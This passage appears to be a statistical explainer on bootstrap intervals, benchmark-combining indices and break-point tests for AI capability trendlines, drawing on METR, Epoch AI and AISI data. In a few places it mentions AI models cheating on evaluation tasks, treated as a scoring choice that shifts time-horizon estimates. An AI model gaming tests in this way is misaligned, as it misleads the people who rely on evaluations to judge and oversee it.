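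Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their item-response specification to match METR's log horizons, and the two agreed almost perfectly (an *R*² of 0.996). This agreement shows that both measures rise in the same pattern, but it can't confirm how many days a doubling takes, because abilities have no natural unit and the rescaling took its unit from METR's horizons. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their fits don't use release dates.

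### Reporting a grid of specifications

An analyst can show the effect of these choices by repeating the analysis under a grid of specifications and reporting the results next to the bootstrap interval. The ten combinations that Kwa and colleagues tried varied only the family weighting and the penalty strength, not the shape of the success curve or the treatment of cheating. A fuller version could work as follows:

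1. Before looking at any doubling times, list the choices that have more than one defensible option, such as the success curve, the correction for noise and the scoring of cheating. Include the option of no penalty or correction.
2. Remove options that clearly predict held-out families worse than the others. Validation can't choose between scoring rules, because they change the results it tries to predict.
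3. Fit the trendline under every combination of the remaining options.
4. Run the bootstrap for each combination, using the same resamples throughout.
5. Report every estimate with its interval, and mark the main specification chosen in advance.

Fitting two specifications to the same resamples, as in a paired bootstrap, gives an interval on the difference between them. One specification may give a horizon about 30% lower than the other in nearly every resample, even though their separate intervals overlap.

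Reporting sampling uncertainty separately from uncertainty about the specification is clearer and more informative than pooling all the resamples into one wide interval. The specifications aren't a random sample from anything, and the pooled result depends on how many versions of each idea the analyst included, so five similar logistic curves would outweigh one spline. An analyst could instead report that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, with a sampling interval of 5 to 66 hours, and that other curves and a noise correction give estimates as low as 7 hours. The same format works for a doubling time, although the grid of specifications should then also include the rival trend shapes discussed in "Testing whether the trend has changed".

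Computing time limits how large the grid can be. Twelve combinations would take METR about 3.6 million logistic fits instead of 300,000. SIMEX would take even more computation, because 200 noisy copies at five noise levels in each of 1,000 resamples would require a million fits for a single AI model. For this reason, METR calculated only point estimates for its noise-adjusted horizons. An analyst can do the same for the options that take the most computation and run the full bootstrap for the rest.

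## Resampling when the data are whole benchmarks

Many benchmarks publish one score per AI model and no results for individual tasks. An analyst who fits a trendline to these scores therefore can't resample tasks or runs. The data form a table with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark and many empty cells. The analyst can bootstrap by resampling the columns, the rows or the individual scores.

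The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts AI models on one scale of general ability. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

### One scale from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They assume that the score of AI model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

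Here *C* is the AI model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. METR's curve has the same shape, but METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans, while this fit estimates it from the scores.

Estimating everything together allows comparisons between AI models that never took the same benchmark. Suppose an old AI model scores 60% on an easy benchmark, a new one scores 40% on a hard benchmark, and a third scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 10% on the hard one. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, the old AI model is 1.8 units below the third and the new one is 1.8 units above it, which puts the new one 3.6 units ahead of the old one.

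Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, using least squares with a small penalty on large values. The current index uses a Bayesian fit instead. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each benchmark has its own noise level, and the priors on ability and difficulty are flat. An AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores near either end are weak evidence of ability. Its published value is the average of all draws from the fit, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

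### Aligning every resample

Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every α while halving every ability and difficulty. The scores therefore don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so the analyst has to fix both.

Ho and colleagues fix them with a benchmark, WinoGrande, which gets a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. The ECI uses two AI models instead, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

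$$\text{ECI}_m=130+20\,\frac{C_m-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}}-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

In a bootstrap, every resample needs this conversion before the analyst compares slopes. Here are three hypothetical resamples for the two anchors and a newer AI model:

| Resample | Raw ability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and the newer AI model | Raw gain over GPT-5 | Newer AI model after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
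| 1 | 1.0, 2.0, 2.6 | 0.6 | 162 |
| 2 | 4.0, 4.5, 4.8 | 0.3 | 162 |
| 3 | 1.0, 2.0, 2.4 | 0.4 | 158 |

The first two resamples give the same result, although one has twice the raw gain of the other. Only the third differs. Percentiles of the raw slopes would mostly reflect arbitrary changes of unit.

If the bootstrap resamples benchmarks, a benchmark is an awkward anchor because some resamples will omit it. With 38 benchmarks, 36% of resamples would leave out WinoGrande. Two AI models can serve as anchors in every resample, provided that the bootstrap keeps the AI models fixed.

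Epoch AI aligns each draw separately, so the two anchors have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other AI model describes its position relative to them. This choice affects the interval widths. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, GPT-5.1 is very close to an anchor and has an interval 2.3 points wide. The interval is 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, released ten months after GPT-5, and 9.3 points wide for the first GPT-4.

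Noise in GPT-5's own scores still changes the gap between the anchors. The formula divides by that gap, so the noise stretches or compresses the distances between all the other AI models. If the raw gap is 10% too large, every slope in ECI points comes out about 9% too low. The ratio of two slopes from the same draw doesn't have this problem, because the shift and the stretch both cancel.

### Benchmarks, AI models or single scores

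Redrawing benchmarks comes closest to METR's redrawing of task families, since it simulates building the index from other benchmarks of the same kind. The draw has to be the same for all AI models:

1. Draw benchmarks with replacement, and count a benchmark twice if it comes up twice.
2. Remove AI models that no longer have enough different benchmarks.
3. Refit all the abilities and difficulties together.
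4. Align the result to the two anchors.
5. Select the frontier AI models again, fit the line and record the slope.

Resampling AI models has the drawbacks described earlier for time horizons. It has another drawback here because each model's scores affect the benchmarks' estimated difficulties, so leaving one model out can change the capability estimates for the others.

Redrawing single scores is the easiest option, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a version of it for separate indices in mathematics and software engineering. The method takes one draw of the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the main fit and holds them fixed. It then resamples each AI model's scores with replacement and refits that model's ability. Ten resamples for each of about 1,000 draws give roughly 10,000 ability estimates per model, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of these estimates form the interval.

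This is separate resampling, in the sense used for METR's tasks, so the interval suits a single AI model better than a slope or a comparison. The resampling is also coarse when an AI model has few scores. The minimum for a domain is two benchmarks, and with two scores, half of the resamples contain one score twice. With four scores, 9% of resamples contain all four, and 34% contain only one or two of them.

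The domain indices couldn't provide a trendline in any case. Their benchmark difficulties come from the general fit, which matches them to general ability. If AI models improved twice as fast in mathematics as in everything else, the fit would largely account for this by giving the mathematics benchmarks larger values of α, and the mathematics index would still rise at the general pace. For this reason, Epoch AI warns against using these indices to compare long-run progress.

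### What the missing task results would add

An analyst without results on individual questions can't resample the questions, but this leaves out only a small part of the error. If a model scores 80% on a 200-question benchmark, the choice of questions gives that score a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. In Ho and colleagues' fit, the mean squared error is 0.0098, so predictions typically miss by about 10 points. Sampling error from the questions would explain less than a tenth of that squared error.

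The rest comes from differences that a single total can't separate. Developers and leaderboards run the same benchmark with different prompts and agent software, and AI models have different strengths and weaknesses. Claude models tend to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fall short on GeoBench, which tests whether models can recognise places from images, while Gemini models beat theirs on GeoBench.

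Benchmarks aren't fully independent units, because a model can be unusually strong across a whole category. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Most of this correlation must reflect general ability, which the fit already accounts for, but any that remains affects the bootstrap. If models that beat their predicted scores on one coding benchmark tend to beat them on the others, the analyst should draw coding benchmarks as a group, as METR does with task families.

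The number of benchmarks is somewhat arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves nearly doubles its weight in their fit. The split would also give the bootstrap an extra unit to resample without adding any data.

### The published intervals

Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, but they don't say how they computed the interval. The error bars on their individual AI models come from a sensitivity test, which changes one model's estimated ability until the fit's loss has risen by 5%. These error bars show how tightly the scores constrain each estimate, but they have no stated coverage.

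Under their conversion to METR's time horizon, 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling time of 4.1 months, with an interval of 3.4 to 5.0 months. The interval doesn't include uncertainty in the conversion, which explains only 85% of the variance in log horizons.

They did test the choice of benchmarks. They dropped a random fraction of the 38, refitted everything, and repeated this 100 times. The median slope was 0.54, and 95% of the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64. This resembles a bootstrap but draws without replacement, so the spread depends on how many benchmarks stay in. For a simple average, if each subset keeps a fraction *f* of the benchmarks, the spread has to be multiplied by

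$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

to match the sampling error. The factor is 1 if half the benchmarks stay in, 2 if 80% do, and 3 if 90% do. The paper doesn't give the fraction. If it was 80%, the choice of benchmarks would make the slope uncertain by about ±0.21 rather than ±0.1, and the main interval would be much too narrow.

Epoch AI reports that the frontier of reasoning models has risen 14 points a year on the index since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, including earlier ones. It refits the line in 500 "bootstrap samples" of the index and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the slopes as a 90% interval. It doesn't say whether these samples are resamples of scores, as in the older method, or draws from the Bayesian fit, though they may be either.

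Epoch AI also publishes a band around the line for each week, so the interval on the slope can be estimated. The band combines the scatter of AI models around the line, which is the same at all dates, with the differences between the 500 lines, which grow with distance from June 2025. The band is narrowest then, at ±3.0 points, and widens to ±5.1 points by the start of 2027. If the distributions are roughly normal, the growth in the squared width implies that the slopes vary by about ±2.6 points a year. The middle of the band rises by 14.9 points a year, so the interval on the slope should be about 12 to 17.5 points a year.

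The line through the published values rises by 14.2 points a year, slightly below the middle of the band. Dividing by a noisy gap between the anchors stretches the upper tail, as taking the reciprocal of a slope does. Reselecting the frontier in each sample could also contribute, because the AI models that set records in a sample are often those whose ability was overestimated in that sample.

Applying the ordinary regression formula to the 13 AI models on the line gives ±1.1 points a year at the same 90% level, so uncertainty about the abilities matters more than the scatter. Combining the two as independent errors gives ±2.9 points a year.

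A slope in ECI points can only be interpreted by comparison with another measure. Epoch AI found when it launched the index that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14.2 points a year implies a doubling time of about 130 days, almost the same as METR's figure of 131 days. The agreement is weak evidence for METR's figure because Epoch based the conversion on METR's horizons.

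### When old and new AI models share few benchmarks

The 1,324 scores fill 19% of the table of 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. Which scores are missing depends on release dates, because evaluators rarely run new AI models on benchmarks they would all pass, or old ones on benchmarks where they would score zero. Comparisons between AI models released several years apart therefore rely on a chain of intermediate models and benchmarks.

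If the benchmarks that connect 2022 to 2024 make the gain look larger than it was, the capability estimate for every later AI model is too high by the same amount, and the trendline's slope is too steep. Having many AI models on both sides of the connection doesn't average this error out.

Resampling benchmarks can disconnect the old AI models from the new ones. If only one of the 38 benchmarks connects them, 36% of resamples leave it out. With two connecting benchmarks, 13% lose both, and with three, 4% lose all of them. The scores in those resamples contain no information about the distance between the two groups. A fit with a penalty that pulls abilities towards zero would still return an estimate, but it would tend to give the groups similar abilities, making the trend too flat. A Bayesian fit with flat priors would show a very wide range instead. The analyst should report how many resamples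 were disconnected, since discarding them hides how much the slope depends on a few benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues left out data from before 2023 in their main analysis because only a few AI models cover those years. Including it adds about 100 scores and lowers the slope to 0.42 units a year (interval 0.37 to 0.46), which is below the main interval. The new interval is also narrower, about ±11% compared with ±20%, even though the ability estimates for early models are much less certain. A longer span of dates narrows any regression interval, but it doesn't strengthen a weak link between old and new models. Progress may have been slower before 2023, or the benchmarks that link old and new models may understate the progress made in those years.

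Some scores are missing because someone chose not to publish them. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and adds its own evaluations and independent leaderboards to reduce this bias. The bootstrap can't correct for the missing scores because it only resamples published ones.

Ho and colleagues looked for a related bias by fitting abilities separately to benchmarks that leading developers report and benchmarks that they don't. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first set, equal to about a fifth of a year of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences that large, with *p*-values from 0.1 to 0.37. The test doesn't establish a bias, but it doesn't rule out one worth a few months. Such a bias would raise the slope only if it grew as developers paid more attention to benchmarks.

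### Time horizons from a single total

An analyst can also try to turn a benchmark's total into a time horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* does this for some of the nine existing benchmarks it compares. One score can't determine both the horizon *h* and the slope β of the success curve, so METR fixes β at 0.6 per doubling of task length, the average on its own suite. It then looks for the *h* at which the predicted average equals the published score *s*:

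$$s=\frac1n\sum_{\text{tasks}}\sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)$$

For multiple-choice questions, the formula also allows for lucky guesses.

The estimated doubling time depends on the assumed β. Suppose all the tasks take people ten minutes, and the best score rises from 20% to 80% in a year. With a β of 0.6, the horizon grows from 2 to 50 minutes, a doubling time of 79 days. With a β of 1.2, it grows from 4.5 to 22 minutes, a doubling time of 158 days. When all the tasks have the same length, doubling β always doubles the doubling time.

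METR checked the method on data where it also had detailed results. On its own suite, horizons estimated from totals alone were usually within 25% of the original ones and always within a factor of two. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the true β is much higher than 0.6, and the method made the trend too steep.

Task lengths are often assumed as well. For a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics contest, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. A bootstrap that holds β and the task lengths fixed makes the same assumptions in every resample, so its interval leaves out the uncertainty in them. Drawing β from the range of values seen on other benchmarks would at least include part of that uncertainty.

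METR found doubling times of two to six months for most of the software, mathematics and science benchmarks, and about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. The spread between domains is far larger than the sampling interval on METR's own trend.

### The UK's cyber horizon

Trendlines with task-level data don't always come with an interval on the slope either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the 80% horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, down from the eight months AISI had estimated in November 2025. The figures apply to attempts limited to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes.

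AISI bootstraps each AI model's horizon with 1,000 hierarchical resamples of tasks and runs, and shows the central 50% and 95% of the resampled horizons. It doesn't report the total number of tasks or AI models, or give an interval for the doubling time. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview passed all six every time, so the upper end of its interval is very high.

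For the trend, AISI instead left out one AI model at a time, excluding Mythos Preview and the later GPT-5.5 from the series. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This shows that no single AI model drives the result, but the range is much narrower than a confidence interval. The leave-one-out standard error for *n* AI models is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_i\big(\hat b_{(i)}-\bar b\big)^2}$$

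where each term compares the slope without AI model *i* to the average of all such slopes. The two extremes correspond to 2.9 and 2.4 doublings a year. Even if every other omission gave a slope exactly halfway between them, the standard error would be at least 0.34 doublings a year for six or more AI models. That makes the 95% interval at least as wide as 3.7 to 6.4 months, before adding the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

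Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method to cybersecurity with ten professional experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. This is inside that range, although Lyptus measures the horizon at 50% success.

### The trendlines compared

The intervals in the table cover different things. The ECI's is a 90% interval, which is about 16% narrower than a 95% interval would be for the same uncertainty.

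| Trendline | Resampling unit | Number of units | AI models on the line | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, since 2019 | Families, tasks and runs | 170 tasks | About 12 | 207 days | 166 to 240 days (95%) |
| METR's current suite, since 2023 | Families, tasks and runs | 228 tasks in about 80 families | 11 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, main result | Not stated | 38 benchmarks | Frontier only, out of 179 | 0.55 units a year | 0.45 to 0.67 (95%) |
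| Ho and colleagues, random subsets | Benchmarks, without replacement | 38 benchmarks | Frontier only, out of 179 | 0.54 units a year | 0.43 to 0.64 (95%) |
| Epoch AI, reasoning models | Not stated | 41 benchmarks | 13 | 14 points a year | About 12 to 17.5 (90%, estimated from the band) |
| AISI, since late 2024 | Tasks and runs, for single horizons only | Not stated | Not stated | 4.7 months | None (4.1 to 5.0 months when leaving out one AI model) |

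## Testing whether the trend has changed

All the intervals so far describe straight lines, which assume a constant pace of progress. Many people think the pace increased in 2024 or later. To test that idea, an analyst has to compare the straight line with a specific alternative.

### A line, a bend or a curve

The simplest alternative is a broken line:

$$\log_2 h = a + b\,d + c\,\max(0,\;d-k)$$

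The slope is *b* before the break date *k* and *b* + *c* after it. If *c* is zero, the model is the ordinary trendline. A positive *c* means progress sped up.

Some analysts allow a jump at the break date *k*, so that the two lines don't have to meet. A jump is a one-time gain in capability, after which growth can continue at the old pace, but a single line fitted across the jump is steeper than that pace. A smooth curve, such as a quadratic in *d*, speeds up throughout and has no break date.

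### Why a fast recent subset is not a test

In its January 2026 table, METR lists doubling times for three starting points:

| AI models included | Old suite | Current suite |
|---|---|---|
| Full series | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The table gives no intervals for the fits since 2024. A doubling time of 89 days would multiply the time horizon by 17 every year. One forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, cites the update as evidence of tenfold yearly growth, up from about threefold before 2024.

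A test for a change in trend should compare the recent period with the earlier one. Comparing 89 days with 196 doesn't do this, because the recent AI models are in both fits. In Epoch AI's index data, described below, the slope after the break is 85% steeper than the slope before it, but only 42% steeper than a single line through the whole series.

Choosing 2024 as the starting point is also a problem. Anyone who has seen the plot knows roughly where the steep part begins, and a subset that starts there will look fast even if the bend is only noise.

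In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was above the long-run trendline, with a *p*-value of 0.006, and wrote that this "may imply" faster growth in 2024 and early 2025. The *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the trend had not changed. They had little confidence in their separate fit for those years, which used seven models.

The *p*-value is for one AI model out of twelve. If each model had a 0.6% chance of being that far from the line, there would be about a 7% chance of at least one being that far away. Correcting for all twelve models this way is too strict for o3, which was the newest model and was not picked for being unusual. Still, one high point isn't enough to tell whether the trend has become faster or o3 was an unusually strong release.

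### What searching for a break costs

Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each of eight successive frontier releases brings a small or a large gain. An analyst sees three small gains followed by five large ones and suspects a break after the third release. The chance of exactly that pattern is 1 in 256, or 0.4%, but this figure overstates the evidence for a break because the analyst would have been just as impressed by a clean switch at any other point. Five patterns switch from small to large with at least two gains on each side, so the chance of seeing one of them is 2%. If slowdowns count too, it is 4%.

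Fitted lines have the same problem. If the true trend across the 17 release dates in Epoch AI's index data is straight, with independent, normally distributed errors, an analyst who fixes the break date in advance and tests at the 5% level will find a false break 5% of the time. The rate rises to about 19% if the analyst tries all dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles, keeps the one that fits best, and tests it as if it had been fixed in advance.

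Analysts often use the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) instead, which penalise a specification for each extra parameter. In the same example, AIC would select the broken line about 27% of the time and BIC about 14%, even though the trend is straight. Both count the break date as one ordinary parameter. But when the slope doesn't change, the break date has no true value, and the search places it wherever the noise looks most like a bend.

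### A bootstrap test that includes the search

A sound test searches simulated data in the same way as the real data. Let RSS₀ be the sum of squared residuals from the single line and RSS_k the sum from a broken line with its break at *k*. For *n* AI models, the improvement is

$$F_k=\frac{\text{RSS}_0-\text{RSS}_k}{\text{RSS}_k/(n-3)}$$

1. Choose the range of possible break dates before looking at the results.
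2. Fit a broken line for every date in the range and keep the largest *F*.
3. Simulate a dataset with no break: keep the release dates, place each AI model on the single line and add noise.
4. Search the simulated dataset in the same way and record its largest *F*.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The *p*-value is the share of simulated datasets with an *F* at least as large as the real one.

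Step 3 is the main difference from the bootstrap for intervals. Ordinary resamples come from the real data, so if the data bend, most resamples bend too. They show how stable the bend is, but not how often chance alone would produce one.

The simulated noise has to resemble the real errors. If neighbouring AI models share errors, several in a row may lie above the line by chance, which looks like a bend. Independent noise rarely produces such runs, so the *p*-value comes out too small. Flipping the signs of residuals in blocks preserves some of the dependence, and a joint bootstrap of the tasks can reproduce errors shared by all the AI models.

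*Bootstrapping Structural Change Tests* (2018) develops bootstrap tests for breaks at unknown dates. The analyst looks for breaks one at a time and, after finding one, tests one break against two. Someone who claims that progress sped up in 2024 and again in 2025 needs this second test.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, used a test of this kind on AI models' skill at designing machine-learning experiments, which they measured in two ways on eight tasks. The compute multiplier compares how much computing an AI model and a human expert need to reach the same score, while the performance multiplier compares only their final scores. For the compute multiplier, the best-fitting break was on 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2 (*p* < 0.001), and the doubling time fell from 14 months before the break to 3.0 months after it. The performance multiplier showed no significant break.

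They report the largest *F* for two of their tests. They fit two separate lines, so the formula differs slightly from the one above. For 17 AI models, a standard table would give these *p*-values if the break date had been fixed in advance:

| Test | Largest *F* | *p* with a fixed date | *p* from their bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance multiplier over time | 7.2 | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| Compute multiplier against Epoch AI's index | 14.5 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

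In the first row, ignoring the search would make an unremarkable result look strong. The second row replaces the release date with general ability. The break remains, so a general acceleration can't fully explain it. This skill seems to have improved faster relative to general ability.

Searching for the break date also widens the interval on the new doubling time. With the break fixed at 11 December, Jaffe and Sherburn get an interval of 2.3 to 4.8 months. When they choose the break again in each resample, they get 1.7 to 5.0 months. The break lands on the original date in only 48% of the resamples.

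### Epoch AI's claim of 90% faster growth

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024. The analysis covers 149 AI models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. Epoch AI fitted a broken line at each of 5,000 candidate dates and chose the date with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an increase of 85%.

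Epoch AI then resampled the data with replacement, selected the record-setters again and repeated the search. The 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the break date is March 2023 to August 2024. The data therefore give little information about the exact date, or about whether progress sped up by a third or tripled.

As evidence for the break, Epoch AI reports that the broken line scored better than the single line in 90% of resamples by AIC and about 80% by BIC. These shares show only how stable the preference for the broken line is, because the resamples come from data that already contain the bend. They also overstate the support for the broken line, because AIC and BIC count repeated points as extra evidence.

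A rough test on the published scores gives moderate evidence of a change. The largest *F* is 10, which gives a *p*-value of 0.007 for a fixed date and about 0.03 after accounting for searching for the date, if the errors are independent.

Progress was also uneven within the earlier period. The best score rose by 14.6 points in the 14 weeks from Gopher to GPT-3.5, then by only 8.6 in the next 25 months. The early scores are very uncertain. Gopher's interval, for example, runs from 82 to 110. Those first few scores make the earlier trend steeper, so they may make the acceleration look smaller than it was.

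Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep. That is just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. Their result isn't independent confirmation, since Epoch AI built its index on their method.

### The same test on METR's horizons

Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, in October 2024. That result depends on the release dates it uses for the models. Its table uses the release dates of the versions METR ran, which puts GPT-2 in November 2019, the substitute for GPT-3.5 in September 2023 and GPT-4o in November 2024. On those dates, the GPT-3.5 substitute and GPT-4o set no record, so they drop out of the fit. With the original release dates, GPT-2 moves to February 2019, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o count as record-setters in March 2022 and May 2024.

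The next table shows broken-line fits to the same old-suite horizons under both sets of dates. A single line fitted to the 17 AI models with the original dates gives a doubling time of 196 days, which matches METR's figure. The *p*-values account for the search for the breakpoint and again assume independent errors.

| Dates | AI models | Best break | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | *p* |
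|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original releases | 17 | May 2024 | 225 days | 135 days | 0.002 |
| Epoch AI's table | 15 | October 2024 | 199 days | 138 days | 0.03 |

The two versions give similar estimates of the recent pace but different estimates of the earlier one. Both support a bend, but the smaller *p*-value is probably too low. If shared errors halve the information from the 17 AI models, it rises to between 0.02 and 0.06. The estimate of the earlier pace also depends heavily on the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

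Growth after the break is much slower than the 109-day doubling time that METR gives for the old suite since 2024. Even a separate line through the 12 record-setting models since 2024 gives a doubling time of 132 days, so METR presumably selected its AI models differently.

Another forum post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, used BIC to compare a one-line fit with a two-line fit, and repeated the comparison thousands of times, leaving out a random 20% of the points each time. The median break between the two lines was in April 2024, but the middle 90% of the breaks ran from January 2023 to May 2024. One commenter had predicted this instability, because in his experience the location of such a break is rarely robust.

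The date of the break affects whether reasoning models could explain the faster trend. According to the post, the faster trend began months before the September 2024 release of o1-preview, the first AI model trained to reason at length before answering, which counts against that explanation. With Epoch AI's dates, the best-fitting break comes just after o1-preview, so the timing no longer counts against it.

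*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a bend in the time horizons may not corroborate a bend in the index, because people design benchmarks around the AI models of the day and both measures could share the same artefact.

### Moss's comparison of trend shapes

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, asked whether growth was exponential or faster than exponential. This is the Bayesian item-response analysis that gave much shorter 80% horizons than METR's. It treats each AI model's ability as a trend plus a deviation of its own. Moss fitted four trends to results from METR's current suite, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025:

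| Trend in ability | Parameters | Growth of the time horizon | Average date for a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Exponential | September 2028 |
| Quadratic | 3 | Faster than exponential | November 2027 |
| Power law | 3 | Faster or slower than exponential | January 2028 |
| Saturating | 4 | Levels off | Almost never |

The linear trend has a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days), with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. This matches METR's estimate for the period since 2023. Moss warns that the interval is too narrow because it treats the human times as exact.

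Moss compared the trends by scoring how well each predicted results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, and the predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate. Moss concludes that the choice between the trends depends on prior beliefs. However, the data were evidence against slower-than-exponential growth within the power-law family. Moss learned nothing from a fifth trend, in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date, because the data hardly changed the prior on that date.

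The trends are hard to tell apart. If the pace rises steadily from two to four doublings a year over 33 months, the resulting curve is never more than 0.46 doublings from its best-fitting straight line, while a typical horizon is uncertain by about one doubling. Much of that error is common to all the AI models and doesn't bend the trend, but the rest can easily hide a curve this shallow.

The scoring method may also make the trends look more alike than they are. If it leaves out individual results, as is usual, the AI model's other results still determine its estimated ability, whichever trend is assumed. Leaving out whole AI models, or all results after a certain date, would test the trends more strictly.

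After learning from Kwa that METR had data going back to 2019, Moss refitted the four trends to all the AI models. The trends' scores differed by only about three points, but he saw a "visible kink" that no smooth trend followed well, though he didn't fit a broken line. He places the kink near the start of the current suite's data, so his main result, that the data since then can't settle whether growth has kept speeding up, is compatible with a bend in 2024.

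In a reply in the discussion, METR guessed that a straight line and a power law slightly faster than exponential would fit the full range best. A statistician who works with METR and had built a similar Bayesian version mostly discussed the 80% horizons. He thought Moss's were too short because Moss had measured how much difficulty varies using tasks that included some whose human times were only estimated. He also said that critics pay too little attention to the estimated times. Errors in those times matter more for the trend's shape because they could bend its recent end.

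### Testing shapes by prediction

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the harder kind of test. It fits eight curve shapes to the data up to a certain date, predicts the next six months, then moves the date forward and repeats. It does this for four measures: the index, METR's log horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

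On the first three measures, a single line fitted to data since 2023 predicted worse than several alternatives with faster growth. The best alternative used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. On WeirdML, the single line predicted best, but that measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

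This is good evidence against a constant pace since 2023, at least in programming and mathematics, but much weaker evidence for any particular alternative. Several curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate and that its ranking isn't a formal test. The forecast periods also overlap, so those for METR's horizons amount to only about four separate half-years.

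### What the 2026 results add

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's data and predicts that AI models' abilities will level off soon. Its curve fits the past data more closely than METR's exponential does, but the paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't rigorous because its curve has more parameters.

The index shows no sign of levelling off. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, with data to September 2026, still rises by 14 points a year. That is within the range of 13 to 18 that the broken-line fit gave for the period after April 2024. The two estimates use many of the same AI models, but the later data suggest that the faster pace has continued without accelerating further.

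METR's time horizons are less informative about 2026. Including Claude Opus 4.6 shortens the estimated recent doubling time, while including GPT-5.6 Sol can shorten or lengthen it, depending on how METR scores cheating. Because the task suite is nearly saturated, an apparent plateau or speed-up could be an artefact of the tasks. Testing for a second break requires the longer tasks that METR is adding.

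## From an interval on the line to a forecast

An analyst makes a forecast by extending the trendline past the last AI model in the data. The interval on the doubling time captures only part of the forecast's uncertainty, because the forecast also depends on how high the line is and how far individual models fall from it.

### The slope, the line and the next AI model

Let *s* be the typical distance of AI models from the line, in doublings, and *S* the sum of their squared distances from the average release date, in years. For a date *x*₀ years from that average, the regression formulas for *n* AI models are:

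$$\text{slope: } \pm\frac{t\,s}{\sqrt S}\qquad \text{line: } \pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac{x_0^2}{S}}\qquad \text{next AI model: } \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{x_0^2}{S}}$$

Here *t* is the cutoff from Student's t-distribution, which is 2.23 for twelve AI models at the 95% level. The range for the slope doesn't depend on the date. The range for the line combines the error in its height (1/*n*) with the error in its slope, whose effect grows with distance from the mean date. The extra 1 in the last formula accounts for the new AI model's own deviation from the line, which makes the range a prediction interval.

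For the twelve AI models in the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues, the average release date is about August 2023 and *S* is about 43. Their *R*² of 0.96 implies an *s* of about 0.75 doublings. The slope is then 1.76 ± 0.25 doublings a year. The other two ranges, as factors in either direction, are:

| Date | Line's value | 95% range for the line | 95% range for the next AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
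| August 2023 | 7 minutes | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| April 2025 | 1 hour | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Mid-2029 | 167 hours | 3.0 | 4.9 |

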